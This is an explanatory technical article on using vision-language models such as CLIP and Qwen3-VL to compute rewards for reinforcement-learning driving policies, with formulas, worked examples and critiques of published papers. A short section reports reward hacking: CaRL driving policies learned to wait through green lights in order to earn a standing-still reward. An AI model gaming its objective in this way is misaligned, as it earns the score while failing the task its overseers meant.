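# Vision-language model feedback as a reward for driving policies

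## What does it mean to reward a driving policy with a vision-language model?

A driving policy is a neural network that turns what a car observes into steering, throttle and brake. One way to train it is reinforcement learning. The policy drives in a simulator, receives a reward after every short step, which is a number rating how things are going, and gradually adjusts to earn higher rewards. Engineers have mostly written the reward formula by hand, and have sometimes fitted it to the judgements of people who watched the agent. Since 2024, several research groups have instead taken the reward from a vision-language model (VLM). A VLM learns from images and text together, and can compare an image with a sentence or answer questions about the image.

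### Reinforcement learning in one car

*VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical set-up. At each step the policy receives an observation made up of a bird's-eye image showing the road, lane boundaries and other traffic; the car's steering, throttle and speed; and the next 15 points of the planned route. It returns an action, which is two numbers between −1 and 1. The first sets the steering, from full left to full right, and the second is throttle when positive and brake when negative. The simulator then moves the traffic forward, and the policy receives a reward and a new observation. An episode is a series of these steps that ends after 3,000 metres, or earlier if the car hits something, strays more than 3 metres from the centre line, or stays below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds.

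Training aims at the discounted return rather than at the next reward alone:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Because the return includes later rewards, a crash penalty also lowers the return of actions taken shortly before the crash, so a policy can learn to brake early.

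Several algorithms can update the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for randomness so the policy keeps exploring. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from newly collected drives and limits how far each update can move the policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return of each action on a short, fixed list and picks the best, so it suits commands like "change lane left" better than continuous steering.

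Two simulators recur in this research. CARLA renders three-dimensional towns with realistic vehicle dynamics. Huang and colleagues trained their policies in its Town 2, a compact European-style layout, among 20 other cars. The much simpler highway-env shows a multi-lane road from above, with cars as coloured rectangles. In *LORD* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2024), the policy chose only lane and speed changes in this simulator. A method that works in this setting has not yet been tested on junctions, pedestrians or continuous steering.

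### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a typical hand-written reward. It adds up four terms: the distance gained along the lane, the speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, a deduction for drifting from the lane centre, and a final bonus for arriving or penalty for crashing or leaving the road. Each term is sensible, but somebody has to choose its weight, and together the weights determine how much progress makes up for a crash.

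In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared the total reward for two cases, using the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison. In one case, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher total. They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US, though one function came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error until the policy looked acceptable.

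A heavier crash penalty is not an easy fix. If the reward only punishes collisions and does not reward progress, the best strategy is often to stay still, as *DriveMind* (2025) notes of one such baseline. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that adding too many reward terms sends conflicting signals and obscures the main task. What counts as good driving also varies with region, weather and road type, a difficulty that *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses.

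Some distinctions are very hard to capture in a formula. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group as *VLM-RL*, gives the example of a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping into the road. The two may be nearly the same distance from the car but call for quite different responses. Researchers hope a VLM can make this kind of distinction.

People can see the difference, but their time costs money. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their cheaper method, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and a second network learned to predict a reward from their choices. Contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, which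 took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. That is affordable for an Atari game or a simple simulated robot. Town traffic would presumably cost more because the moments that matter most are rare, so people would have to compare many more pairs. Each comparison also conveys little information, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL-VLM-F*.

### The reward is a proxy

Whatever its source, the reward is a proxy for good driving. Training raises this number, and the learning algorithm has no other measure of good driving. If exploration turns up a behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the task, the updates strengthen that behaviour just as they would strengthen good driving.

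*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of policies exploiting a popular hand-written reward in CARLA. The reward encourages the policy to match a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly. Some policies learned to sit through the green phase and wait for the next red one, when standing still again earned a high reward. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the final policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

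This is reward exploitation, behaviour that earns a high proxy reward while failing at the driving task. It is more commonly called reward hacking, a name Knox and colleagues consider unfair to the agent, which is correctly optimizing a flawed function. The problem remains with a VLM, whose errors are spread through a large network and show up only when someone tests it on scenes. With a hand-written formula, an engineer can at least read the weights and test them on two imagined drives.

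### How a model connects pictures with words

Most of the early VLM rewards use CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Training processed 32,768 pairs at a time, pushing the vectors of each true pair together and the vectors of all the mismatched pairs apart.

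The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths, so that only direction matters. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. CLIP's vectors have far more entries, but the arithmetic is the same. A picture of a crash should thus score higher against "two cars have collided" than a picture of an empty street does, but this isn't guaranteed, because CLIP learned to match captions to pictures. It wasn't trained to judge how dangerous a scene is or to predict what will happen next.

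A generative VLM writes text about its input. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang et al.) uses Qwen3-VL, a generative VLM that can take several successive camera frames and describe the risk in them. The frames show motion, which a single still image can't, but each answer takes far more computation than a CLIP score.

### Three ways to get a reward from a VLM

In the simplest method, the designer writes a language goal, a sentence describing a state to reach or avoid, and CLIP measures how well each scene matches it. A reward that uses this score, alone or as part of a larger formula, is a similarity reward. Ye and colleagues chose the sentence "a collision is happening" and gave the policy a higher reward the less the scene resembled it. They argued that "drive safely" is too vague to picture because there are endless ways to be safe, while everybody can imagine a collision.

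A fixed sentence cannot describe a new hazard, such as a cyclist who has just appeared, so other designs have a generative VLM describe the risk during training. In *DriveVLM-RL*, a small detector scans the front camera for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and animals. When it finds one, Qwen3-VL writes a short description of the danger. CLIP then measures how well the scene matches the description, and this measure is used to compute part of the reward. The detector saves computation, because calling Qwen3-VL at each of the millions of training steps would take far too long.

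The remaining approach replaces the human judge with a VLM. In Wang and colleagues' robot experiments, the VLM picks which of two images is closer to the goal, and a reward network learns from those picks much as Christiano and colleagues' network learned from people's. Driving researchers have applied the idea to planned paths. *DriveCritic* (2025) has a VLM choose the more reasonable of two paths. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) has a VLM choose the best of twelve and trains a path-prediction network directly on the choices, without computing a separate reward. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small VLM to grade a path on collisions, progress, legality and other points, and uses the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning.

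### What falls outside the idea

In all these designs, the VLM judges the driving and a separate system drives. Other systems let the VLM control the car, but inference is slow. Huang and colleagues estimate that one VLM inference takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds, while a vehicle's control cycle allows only 20 to 100. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 to 28 metres during one inference. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) likewise describes real-time control by large vision-language-action models, which turn images into driving commands, as infeasible without special engineering. A VLM can also hallucinate, producing text that does not fit the image, and Xu and colleagues add that further training on driving data can erode the general knowledge that made the model attractive.

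Using a language model to write reward code is a separate approach. Revolve, a comparison method in both of Huang and colleagues' studies, has a language model propose reward functions as code and improves them over many rounds with human feedback. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) also has a code-producing agent write reward terms. The resulting reward is still a formula, and it usually uses exact quantities from the simulator, such as positions and speeds, whereas a VLM reward comes from looking at the scene. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) combines the two approaches by searching through many reward functions for a racing game and having a VLM compare the resulting agents.

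Because the VLM only supplies the reward, engineers can usually remove it once training ends. Huang and colleagues discard the detector, CLIP and Qwen3-VL, and run only the policy network in the car. Ye and colleagues also discard their reward model. Removing the VLM eliminates the delay of running it, but it can then no longer correct the policy on the road, and whatever the policy learned from it, including errors, remains in the policy's weights. Chen and colleagues, however, also use their grading model after training, to choose among the paths that a planner proposes.

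### How to read the results

Most comparisons in this field use four measures. Three of them are success rate, collision rate and collision speed. Success rate is the share of test routes on which the car reaches its destination, and both of Huang and colleagues' studies measure it on ten fixed routes. Collision rate is the share of episodes that contain a collision. Collision speed is the car's speed at impact, which indicates severity.

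Route completion has two meanings. During training, Huang and colleagues count the routes that the car finishes in one episode, so the figure can exceed 1. In the tests of *VLM-RL*, it is the average share of a route that the car covers. Collision speed also has two meanings in *DriveVLM-RL*. The training figure is an average over all steps, the great majority of which involve no collision, while the test figure is an average over collisions only.

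A safety figure for a driving policy can't be interpreted without a progress figure, because a car that barely moves has few collisions. In the training results of *VLM-RL*, the agent with the lowest collision rate, 0.013, averaged 0.01 km/h and covered 0.21 metres per episode. The paper's own policy had a collision rate of 0.68 but covered 1,780 metres per episode. The rate is measured per episode, not per kilometre, so a policy that drives farther has more chances to crash in each episode.

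## How does a sentence become a reward?

The simplest reward is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for a picture and a sentence. Researchers tried this on simulated robots before anyone used it for driving. Most later formulas fix a weakness in this simple reward, and several of the fixes are nearly the same algebraically.

### Plain similarity

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the reward

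R(s) = sim(v, g)

where v is CLIP's vector for a picture of the current state s, and g is its vector for the sentence. To make a simulated humanoid kneel, they wrote "a humanoid robot kneeling". The sentence stays the same throughout training, so CLIP encodes it once and then has only pictures to process. By their account, Mahmoudieh and colleagues had already rewarded robotic manipulation with CLIP and a sentence in 2022, but had to retrain the image encoder on robot data first. Rocamonde and colleagues left CLIP as it was.

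A human rater judged that the humanoid learned five of eight tasks, among them kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It never learned to cross its arms, and it managed hands on hips in 64% of trials. The researchers suspect that CLIP can't distinguish these poses from ordinary standing. With the largest public version of CLIP, the humanoid knelt in every trial, and with three smaller versions it never did. Replacing the simulator's original colours with more realistic ones raised the success rate for kneeling from 36% to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The likely reason is that CLIP learned from internet pictures, so its scores are less useful for scenes that look nothing like them.

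Plain similarity has another weakness, which better graphics would not fix. A standing humanoid robot already matches most of the description "a humanoid robot kneeling", so its pose changes the score only a little. The policy has to learn from that small change, which anything else that shifts the score can hide.

### Repairs from robotics

Rocamonde and colleagues dealt with the constant part by adding a baseline sentence for the neutral case, here "a humanoid robot". Call its vector b. The line from b to g then leads from any humanoid robot towards a kneeling one, and the reward measures the picture mainly along this line:

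R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α·proj(v) + (1 − α)·v − g‖²

All the vectors have length 1, and proj(v) is the point on the line nearest to v. The formula reduces to plain similarity at α = 0 and depends only on the picture's position along the line at α = 1. For values in between, it multiplies the squared length of the part of v that lies off the line by (1 − α)², so that part counts a quarter as much at α = 0.5. The researchers avoided α = 1 as a default because the line may leave out something relevant, and most intermediate values did better than either extreme. The projection is an optional refinement, since the humanoid learned its five tasks with α = 0.

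A still picture also can't show an action, such as closing a drawer. In the same month, Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, therefore scored a video of the whole episode. They used S3D, a model that learned to match text with short clips of people doing everyday tasks. The simulator records 128 frames, and the method keeps 32 of them, the clip length that S3D takes. The reward at step t is

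r(t) = 0 before the last step, and r(T) = z_text · z_video at the last step T

where the two z's are S3D's vectors for a sentence such as "robot closing green drawer" and for the video.

Scoring the whole motion delays the reward until the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward given after 128 steps is discounted to about 28% of its value at the start, and it doesn't show which of the 128 actions earned it. That may be tolerable for a robot arm making one movement, but a drive of several kilometres contains hundreds of separate decisions. When Huang and colleagues tested RoboCLIP in CARLA for their *VLM-RL* paper, they replaced the episode score with a CLIP similarity for every frame, so the method labelled "RoboCLIP" in their results is plain CLIP similarity.

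A raw similarity also leaves open whether the agent has reached the goal. Is 0.25 high enough? Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, answered this by making goals compete. Their method, which the driving papers call VLM-SR, compares the picture with the wanted goal and with a fixed set of other goals, and converts the similarities into a probability:

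p = exp(sim(v, g)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(v, g′)/τ)

The sum runs over all the goals g′ in the set, including the wanted one. The temperature τ controls how sharply the formula separates close scores. If a picture has similarity scores of 0.25 for the wanted goal and 0.22 and 0.20 for two others, p is about 95% with τ = 0.01 and 43% with τ = 0.1. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β, and otherwise 0.

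Baumli and colleagues used this reward for finding and moving objects in a simulated house and for opening apps on an Android phone. In the phone tasks, the wording changed the results considerably. Sentences of the form "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because CLIP was trained on captions, which describe pictures rather than give orders. This lesson about wording also applies to driving, but the reward threshold suits driving poorly. Opening an app either succeeds or fails, and the episode ends once the reward is 1. Safe driving has no such endpoint, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't show the policy when a situation is gradually getting worse.

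### Describing danger instead of safety

All of these formulas need a sentence describing the state the agent should reach. For a car, the obvious choice is something like "a car is driving safely". Huang and colleagues used that sentence, with "a car" as the baseline, when they tried the projection method in CARLA.

Ye and colleagues had already rejected sentences of this kind in *LORD* as too vague to picture. "A humanoid robot kneeling" describes a pose, but the vector for "ego is driving safely" (the ego is the car that the policy drives) gives CLIP little to compare a traffic scene with. Their reward instead turns round the similarity to a collision sentence:

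R(s) = 1 − sim(v, n)

where n is the vector of the undesired sentence.

They tested the argument by training other policies on the similarity to a sentence about driving safely. The policies trained with the collision sentence succeeded more often in traffic denser than the training traffic. This supports the argument, but the test changed the formula as well as the sentence, because the collision reward is 1 minus the similarity and the safe-driving reward is the similarity itself. If similarities vary between 0.20 and 0.25, the collision reward varies between 0.75 and 0.80 per step. When a crash ends the episode and all further reward, the collision reward works largely as a constant reward for surviving, and CLIP's similarity score changes it by only about 6%. An agent that Ye and colleagues trained on a constant reward alone matched the success rate of their image version in two of three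 traffic settings. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the 1 in the formula rather than the sentence.

The formula also doesn't reward progress, so a parked car scores well because it looks nothing like a collision. In a further test, Ye and colleagues added a separate reward for speed.

They built the reward in an image, a video and a text version:

- The image version gives CLIP the overhead picture that highway-env draws.
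- The video version gives S3D the latest 30 frames, so that speed can count: the same gap between two cars is more dangerous if they are closing fast.
- The text version uses no picture at all. A program calculates the time to collision with each nearby car from distance and relative speed. If the time falls below a set limit, the program writes a sentence saying that a collision will happen in so many seconds, or would happen after a lane change to the left or right. SentenceBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, then compares this with "a collision is happening".

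In the text version, a hand-written calculation on exact simulator data detects danger, and the language model only converts the result into a score. This version is a useful comparison for the other two, but it doesn't show that a model can recognise danger visually.

Highway-env's plain rectangles were a problem for the versions that use images. The ego car is green, the other cars are blue, and cars that crash turn red. Few drawings like this on the internet would have captions describing a collision. Ye and colleagues replaced the rectangles with realistic pictures of cars seen from above, white for the ego car and blue for the rest, and removed the background. They also changed the sentence to "White car collides with a blue car." Only the reward used these pictures, while the policy received a table of the positions, speeds and directions of nearby cars.

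To check the result, they plotted the rewards against the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed. Actual collisions received lower rewards in all three versions, and the reward tended to fall as the time to collision shortened, at least when the cars were close. At larger distances, or when the ego car was slower, distance and speed difference alone were not enough to judge whether the reward made sense.

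### Tuning CLIP to give instructions

*CLIP-RLDrive* (Doroudian and Taghavifar, 2024) also used highway-env, but adapted CLIP to the simulator rather than changing the simulator to suit CLIP. The car had to turn left at a crossroads without traffic lights, and once a second the policy chose to slow down, keep its speed or speed up.

The researchers collected 500 pictures of the junction and paired each with a one-sentence instruction for that situation. They trained CLIP further on these pairs, adjusting only its upper layer. With so few examples, this keeps most of what CLIP had learned and needs less computation. Some tuning was probably unavoidable, because an ordinary caption might describe two cars near a junction but would be unlikely to include an instruction for one of them to slow down.

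During reinforcement learning, the tuned CLIP compares the current picture with a sentence for each of the three actions, and the best match becomes its suggestion. If the policy chose the same action, it receives

R = R_basic + 1.2 × sim(v, a)

where a is the vector of the matching instruction. If it chose another action, it receives only R_basic, a conventional reward of 1 for an efficient speed, 2 for reaching the destination and −5 for a collision. A similarity of 0.5, to take an illustrative value, would add 0.6. The bonus can never exceed 1.2, so a single crash outweighs several steps of obedience. Doroudian and Taghavifar chose the weight of 1.2 to keep the basic reward from dominating.

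Unlike the other designs, this one uses sentences that name the action to take. In *LORD*, the sentence describes a state of the road, and the policy has to discover which actions avoid that state. Here, the people who wrote the 500 instructions decided when the car should slow down, and CLIP extends their judgement to new pictures of the same junction. This guides the policy more directly, but it loses much of the original appeal of using a model trained on data from across the internet, which might recognise dangers nobody had labelled.

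### Contrasting language goals

In *VLM-RL*, published in the same month as *CLIP-RLDrive*, Huang and colleagues returned to an unmodified CLIP. Their criticism of *LORD* was that a policy told only what to avoid gets little guidance about what to do. They paired the collision sentence with a desirable one and subtracted:

R(s) = 0.5 × sim(v, p) − 0.5 × sim(v, n)

Here p is the vector for "the road is clear with no car accidents", and n is the vector for "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The two weights must add up to 1, so a larger first weight would put more emphasis on reaching the good state and less on avoiding the bad one. The weights were set equal for simplicity.

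Huang and colleagues explain the benefit by comparison with people, who learn well from contrasting examples. The algebra suggests a more concrete reason. For vectors of length 1, the formula equals

R(s) = ½ v · (p − n)

so the picture is compared only with the difference between the sentences. Both mention a road and cars. Any picture of traffic matches those words to some extent, and subtraction removes most of that shared match. What remains depends on how the sentences differ, which is mainly in whether there has been a crash.

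This is very close to the projection from robotics. At α = 1, that reward depends on the picture only through sim(v, g) − sim(v, b), and it rises with this difference over the range that matters. *VLM-RL* in effect replaces the neutral baseline with an opposite. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an earlier robot reward, ZeST, that also used opposites. ZeST multiplies the change in the picture since the start of the episode by the difference between an instruction and its reverse, such as opening and closing a microwave. Within an episode, subtracting the starting picture shifts every reward by the same amount, so ZeST ranks pictures by the same kind of contrast. *VLM-RL* adds the choice of sentences for traffic and what it does with the score afterwards.

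The paper also offers proofs that the contrast works, but they establish less than they seem to. One shows that maximizing the reward draws the policy towards the good state and away from the bad one, but it assumes that CLIP's vectors capture the meaning of the scene accurately, which is the main thing in doubt. Another shows that a small change in the picture's vector can change the contrast only by a limited amount. The paper concludes from this that two sentences are more robust than one, but the limit it derives is the same for a pair as for a single sentence.

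### The combined reward

Huang and colleagues did not expect the contrast to be enough by itself. CLIP picks up the general character of a scene but misses fine detail, and no single pair of sentences covers everything that makes driving good. They therefore used the score to set a target speed, and combined it with measurements from the car. The calculation has four steps:

1. Limit the contrast score to the window from −0.03 to 0. Anything below −0.03 becomes −0.03, and anything above 0 becomes 0.
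2. Rescale the result to the range from 0 to 1: c = (limited score + 0.03) / 0.03.
3. Multiply by the top speed to get the target speed: v_target = c × v_max.
4. Compute the combined reward from the car's actual speed v_car and three other factors:

R_combined = (1 − |v_car − v_target| / v_max) × f_centre × f_angle × f_stability

The bracketed term measures speed tracking and equals 1 when the car drives exactly at the target speed. The other factors measure how close the car is to the middle of the lane, how well it points along the road, and how steadily it holds its position in the lane. Each lies between 0 and 1. The total reward is this reward times a weight, plus a task reward of 1 for success.

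Multiplying the factors prevents the policy from making up for a fault in one with a high score in another, because a factor of 0 makes the combined reward 0 however good the others are. In a weighted sum, a car could make up for poor lane position by going faster. Multiplication also leaves designers fewer weights to choose, but they still choose the window, the top speed and the shape of three factors, so much of the reward is still written by hand.

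In this formula, CLIP's score affects only the target speed. The steering factors reward only keeping to the lane. If a cyclist is on the right and the left lane is free, CLIP can lower the target speed, but no term rewards steering around the cyclist.

Pseudocode in an appendix to the paper rescales the score differently, by subtracting the limited score from 1. This is probably a mistake, because it would hold the target at or slightly above top speed in every scene. In the paper's case studies, the reward is close to zero while the car speeds towards a stationary vehicle and highest once the car has stopped behind it, which fits the steps above.

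CLIP can score pictures in batches instead of running at every moment of driving. Training stores each step in a buffer, and at intervals CLIP processes a batch of stored pictures and the program writes the resulting rewards back. SAC can learn this way because it reuses old experience. Running CLIP less often matters because Huang and colleagues used ViT-bigG-14, a CLIP model with over a billion parameters. Rocamonde and colleagues needed the same model to train their humanoid to kneel.

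*DriveMind* keeps the equal-weight contrast but adds it to the reward as a separate term instead of using it to set the speed. The reward also includes the product of speed tracking, centring, heading and stability. The paper describes this product as a strict safety veto, since any factor of 0 makes the whole product 0. But a zero product doesn't cancel the contrast term, so a car that has left its lane can still collect reward for a scene that resembles the "ideal" sentence.

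### A worked example

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the top speed is 30 km/h and a picture has a similarity of 0.20 to the clear-road sentence and 0.22 to the collision sentence. The contrast score is 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.22 = −0.01. Rescaling gives (−0.01 + 0.03) / 0.03 = 0.67, so the target speed is 20 km/h. If another car then pulls in ahead and the similarity to the collision sentence rises to 0.24, the score drops to −0.02, the rescaled value to 0.33 and the target speed to 10 km/h.

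| Similarity to the collision sentence | Contrast score | Rescaled | Target speed | Speed tracking for a car at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 30 km/h | 0.67 |
| 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 20 km/h | 1 |
| 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.33 | 10 km/h | 0.67 |
| 0.26 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 km/h | 0.33 |

If the car has a centring factor of 0.9, a heading factor of 0.95 and perfect stability, its combined reward at 20 km/h is 1 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.86 before the other car pulls in. Once that car pulls in, the reward falls to 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.57. Braking to 10 km/h would bring it back to 0.86.

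A change of 0.06 in one similarity thus moves the target between full speed and a standstill, and an error of 0.01 shifts it by 5 km/h. The upper end of the window is generous, because the target reaches top speed once the clear-road sentence matches as well as the collision sentence. The window also discards information at its lower end. In one of the paper's case studies, a side collision, the score fell to −0.14, far below the limit, and the formula treats this exactly like −0.03.

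The window also depends on the model. In the same case study, the smallest CLIP model's output stayed near −0.02, so with this window the target would stay at about a third of top speed before, during and after the crash. Huang and colleagues set the limits empirically, so they will probably need to be set again if the model, the sentences or the style of the pictures changes.

### Which picture does CLIP receive?

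*LORD* computes its reward from an overhead drawing, and *DriveMind* likewise gives CLIP bird's-eye images. It is less clear which view *VLM-RL* uses. Huang and colleagues write that the reward comes from the on-board camera, and that they shrink CARLA's camera images to the 224 × 224 pixels that CLIP takes. They present this as more realistic than *LORD*. But their case study of the side collision shows bird's-eye views beside the CLIP scores, and two other case studies show ordinary colour images together with maps in which each kind of object has its own colour. "Camera images" could also mean such maps, because CARLA can produce them with a virtual camera placed above the car.

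The paper leaves open which view the images show, but a bird's-eye view is more plausible because it shows both cars in a collision. A forward-facing camera doesn't show the car it is mounted on and may miss a car that hits from the side or from behind, so "two cars have collided with each other" would often describe something outside the picture.

What the results mean depends on whether CLIP scored camera images or bird's-eye maps. Camera images are fairly close to the photographs CLIP was trained on, and a real car could supply them directly. Bird's-eye maps are made of flat coloured shapes of the kind that Ye and colleagues thought they had to redraw. A simulator produces these maps without error, but a real car has to construct them from its sensors, so any car or pedestrian the sensors miss would also be missing from the image CLIP scores.

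## What changes when a larger model describes the scene during training?

The two fixed sentences in *VLM-RL* are about cars colliding and don't mention pedestrians, so a child running into the road lowers the score only if CLIP scores the picture as slightly more similar to a car crash. Better wording would not fully solve this, because in a single picture somebody at the kerb looks much the same whether they are waiting, stepping out or stepping back. Telling these apart requires several frames and a model that can relate them to each other.

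A generative VLM can describe the scene during training, but it is too slow to do so at every step. At the inference speeds that Huang and colleagues estimate in *DriveVLM-RL*, describing a million training steps one after another would take about 6 to 23 days. Designers therefore have to decide which moments need a description and keep training running while the model generates it.

### Calling the model only when someone is in view

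*DriveVLM-RL* keeps the fixed pair as its base and calculates the same contrast score from it, here called R_static. This time the paper specifies that CLIP scores the bird's-eye image, because no object in that view blocks another.

The new part starts with the front camera, whose images go to YOLOv8, a fast object detector. YOLOv8 can recognise 80 kinds of object, and 11 of them open a "gate" to the larger model: people, bicycles, motorcycles, dogs, horses, sheep, cows, elephants, bears, zebras and giraffes. The gate value g is 1 if at least one of these is in view and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues liken this to human attention, which leaves routine driving to habit until something unusual appears. The rule is cruder than human attention because it ignores where the object is and what it is doing, so a person on the pavement opens the gate just like a person in the road.

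The saving depends on how busy the street is. If the gate opens on a share p of the frames, the average time per frame is

T = T_detector + p × T_VLM

The detector takes only about 0.02 seconds, so the average time per frame depends almost entirely on p, the share of frames on which the gate opens. In four recorded episodes, the gate opened on 11%, 12%, 46% and 66% of the frames, or 46% of all 970 frames. In the busiest episode, it saved only about a third of the calls. Training probably resembles the busier episodes, since the simulated town contains 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles.

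If the detector misses a pedestrian, the scene is never sent to the larger model. The smallest version of YOLOv8 missed a distant pedestrian and mislabeled a fire hydrant as a person, so Huang and colleagues chose the next size up. In one episode, the largest version of YOLOv8 sent 18% of frames to the larger model, compared with 11% for the chosen version. Some of that difference may be due to real people whom the chosen version missed, although the paper describes some of the largest version's detections as redundant.

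Hazards that are not on the list, such as a fallen load or a car that cuts in or runs a red light, never open the gate. Huang and colleagues argue that the bird's-eye score is enough for conflicts between cars. In those conflicts, the semantic part of the reward is therefore the same contrast as in *VLM-RL*, with the same weaknesses. The paper also presents the fixed pair as the fallback when the detector misses a person, but that pair doesn't mention pedestrians.

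One of the paper's real-world examples doesn't fit this design because the gate opens for "an obstacle", which is not among the 11 classes.

### Ten sentences to choose from

Once the gate opens, Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, receives the recent camera frames and the list of detected objects, and must name the current risk in one sentence. The paper describes a three-frame window, but its formula uses four frames.

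According to the main text, Qwen3-VL can draw on ten stock descriptions, adapt them or write new ones. The appendix describes a stricter procedure. The prompt tells the model to explain its reasoning briefly and then copy exactly one description from the list, and a program searches the answer for an exact match. The list contains:

- a cyclist, a pedestrian or a motorcycle, each either "directly ahead on the road" or "crossing the road ahead" (six descriptions);
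- a construction zone, an obstacle or an animal (three descriptions);
- "The road ahead is clear with no obstacles", which also serves when every detected object is more than 50 metres away.

Under this procedure, the larger model sorts scenes into ten categories. This keeps invented details out of the reward, although the model can still pick the wrong category. It also loses much of what a larger model was supposed to add. No description covers a pedestrian waiting on the pavement or about to step off it, the example that motivated the design, so Qwen3-VL has to describe the road as clear or the pedestrian as already on it. The list doesn't mention cars either. If a van pulls out while a cyclist is in view, the closest warning is "an obstacle is on the road".

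### From the description to a target speed

CLIP now compares the current camera picture with the chosen description:

R_dynamic = g × [0.5 × sim(c, p) − 0.5 × sim(c, d)]

Here c, d and p are the vectors of the camera image, the description and the same clear-road sentence as before. The sum of R_static and R_dynamic sets the target speed in the same way as the contrast score in *VLM-RL*. In a collision, a large fixed penalty replaces the whole reward.

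The paper gives −0.1 and 0.2 as example limits for the window that the sum must fit. To illustrate with made-up similarities, suppose the top speed is 30 km/h and the bird's-eye score is −0.01:

| Situation | Camera match with clear road | Camera match with description | R_dynamic | Sum | Target speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate closed | – | – | 0 | −0.01 | 9 km/h |
| Cyclist, strong match | 0.18 | 0.28 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 4 km/h |
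| Cyclist, weak match | 0.18 | 0.16 | +0.01 | 0 | 10 km/h |

In the last row, Qwen3-VL correctly reports a cyclist, but CLIP scores the picture as slightly more like a clear road. The warning then raises the target speed. The formula allows this because the reward depends on how well the picture matches the sentence, not on how dangerous the situation is. A cyclist in plain view 40 metres away could match better than one half hidden 5 metres away.

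The system has a similar weakness with motion. Qwen3-VL receives several frames and may detect that a pedestrian is crossing, but CLIP scores only one frame. The movement affects the reward only through the choice of sentence, and CLIP then has to match "crossing" to a still image. Chen and colleagues' grading model avoids this step by outputting the reward directly.

The formula also treats the tenth description as a risk. When Qwen3-VL describes the road as clear, the program subtracts the picture's similarity to one clear-road sentence from its similarity to another. The two similarities should nearly cancel, leaving R_dynamic close to 0, so this probably does little harm.

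### The gating theorem

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that the gate preserves the information in the larger model's reward. Let R be the reward that the larger model would give without a gate, and let ρ be the detector's recall, the share of safety-critical situations in which it opens the gate. Averaged over those situations,

E[g × R] ≥ ρ × E[R]

With a recall of 90%, the gated reward would keep at least 90% of the average reward over all critical situations. Situations with a closed gate contribute 0, so the gated average equals the recall ρ times the average reward in the situations that the detector catches. The bound follows because the paper assumes that the average in the caught situations is at least as high as the average over all critical situations.

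The theorem also assumes that R is never negative in a critical situation. But the paper describes R_dynamic as a penalty signal, and in its case studies the value drops sharply below zero when a cyclist appears. The appendix's justification is that the similarity to the clear-road sentence is not negative. That may be true, but the formula then subtracts the similarity to the risk description, so the result can still be negative.

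The proof doesn't use this assumption, so the inequality also holds for negative rewards. It sets a minimum on how much of a positive reward remains after the gate, but when the reward is a penalty, it limits how strong the remaining penalty can be.

If nine of ten critical situations have a reward of −0.01 and one very dangerous situation has a reward of −0.21, the average is −0.03. A detector that catches the nine mild cases and misses the dangerous one has a recall of 90%. The gated average is then −0.009, which is indeed greater than 0.9 × −0.03 = −0.027. This example meets every condition that the proof uses, but the missed case makes the average penalty 70% smaller.

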